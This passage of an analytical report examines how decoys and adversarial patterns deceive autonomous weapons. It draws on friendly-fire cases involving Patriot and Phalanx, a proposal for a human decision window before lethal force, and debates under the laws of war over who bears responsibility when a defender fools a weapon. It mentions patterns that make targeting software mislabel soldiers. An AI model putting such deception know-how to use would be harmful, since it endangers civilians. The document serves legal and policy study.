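An army that launches 200 drones a day and takes ten days to discover a new decoy wastes up to 2,000 of them. If observers discover it in two days, the army wastes up to 400. Launching in large numbers makes sense while the enemy cannot yet counter a weapon, as the previous section showed, but it also increases the losses from an undetected flaw. Armies can limit those losses by launching in stages or by running different software on different drones. Losing 2,000 cheap drones kills no crews, and is a disaster mainly if troops on the ground were depending on them.

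The arithmetic behind this reasoning is sound, but there is no public case of an enemy defeating a whole fleet of autonomous weapons at once. The closest is Patriot in 1991, when batteries running the same software failed against the same kind of accidental decoy for most of the war.

### Firing on the wrong party

A decoy can make an automatic weapon hit its own side. In February 1991, off Kuwait, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The frigate *Jarrett* carried a Phalanx, a radar-aimed gun that fires without a human command in its automatic mode. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The Pentagon has recognised this danger since at least 2012, when its Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed decoys and spoofing among the possible causes of an "unintended engagement".

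Having a person in charge does not always prevent such errors. ARI describes the second of Patriot's two friendly-fire incidents in 2003. After the first, in which the operators had less than ten seconds to act, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would need an extra human step. An officer who meant only to prepare then ordered the launchers to be ready, and the system fired at once.

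ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It chose five partly because of research on drivers of automated cars, which found that people understand very little of a situation in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. But the proposal exempts defensive weapons that cannot wait, which would probably include Patriot, ARI's own example. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive a human decision at all.

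The fear that a deceived weapon could start or widen a war rests on analogy. The weapon would have to hit a third party, that party believe the strike was deliberate, and its forces retaliate before anyone explained. Weapons have hit third parties by accident, but ARI mentions escalation only in passing. One recent accident suggests that governments can be patient. In November 2022 a stray missile, probably fired by Ukrainian air defences, killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland and its allies investigated before acting and did not treat it as an attack. But they had time to investigate one missile, so the case offers little guidance on how governments would respond to dozens of strikes during a crisis.

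### When a defender fools the weapon

In May 1982 Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the British fleet off the Falklands. By the usual account, chaff from a British warship drew the missiles away and they hit the supply ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, killing 12 people. If the supply ship had been neutral instead of British, lawyers would have had to decide whether the defenders bore any responsibility for where the missiles went.

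*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) explains that no treaty deals specifically with fooling AI weapons. The general laws of war give a starting point. They allow decoys, camouflage and false signals as ruses. The side that launches a weapon is the attacker, even if a ruse makes the weapon miss, so it must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions.

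Experts disagree about when those duties pass to the defender. Under the Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 text by legal experts, anyone who takes control of an enemy's weapon becomes responsible for it. The manual also covers several cases of partial interference. The table compares the manual's answers with Kwik's.

| What the defender does | Who has the attacker's duties, Oslo Manual | Who has them, Kwik |
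|---|---|---|
| Makes the weapon strike targets of the defender's choice | Defender | Defender |
| Means the weapon to strike civilians, or to strike at random | Defender | Defender |
| Foresees that the weapon will strike at random, without intending it | Weapon's user | Defender |

The experts differ on the last row. William Boothby, a legal scholar, argues that the defender, like a fencer who parries a blow without choosing where it lands, has not made an attack. Kwik thinks the answer should depend on what the defender could foresee. A pattern that fools a camera may be invisible to people, so the weapon's user may be unable to discover it in time. If the defender didn't have to consider civilians either, nobody would have to.

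Under Kwik's test, a defender who tricks drones into detecting tanks in an empty field bears little responsibility, but one who does so beside a crowded market must weigh the likely civilian deaths, as an attacker would. Awkwardly, a defender who has captured a drone and studied its software has heavier duties than one who has not, because they can foresee more. Hiding soldiers from a drone's camera would not normally count as an attack, because it makes violence less likely.

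Both sides keep some responsibility. Even a defender who is not legally the attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, and may not use a trick that will obviously make the weapon fire into a crowded street. The weapon's user must keep checking that it is reliable, and cannot use the enemy's deception to excuse a reckless launch.

Kwik leaves open whether it is lawful to make the software mistake soldiers for Red Cross staff. Feigning protected status to gain an enemy's trust, and then attacking him, is perfidy, which the laws of war forbid. Kwik leans towards the view that the rule protects people's trust and that nobody can betray a machine. But if an operator sees the false label and cancels a strike, the pattern has deceived a person. The case against the defender would be stronger if he designed the pattern to produce that label than if he only wanted the software to label soldiers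 as something else.
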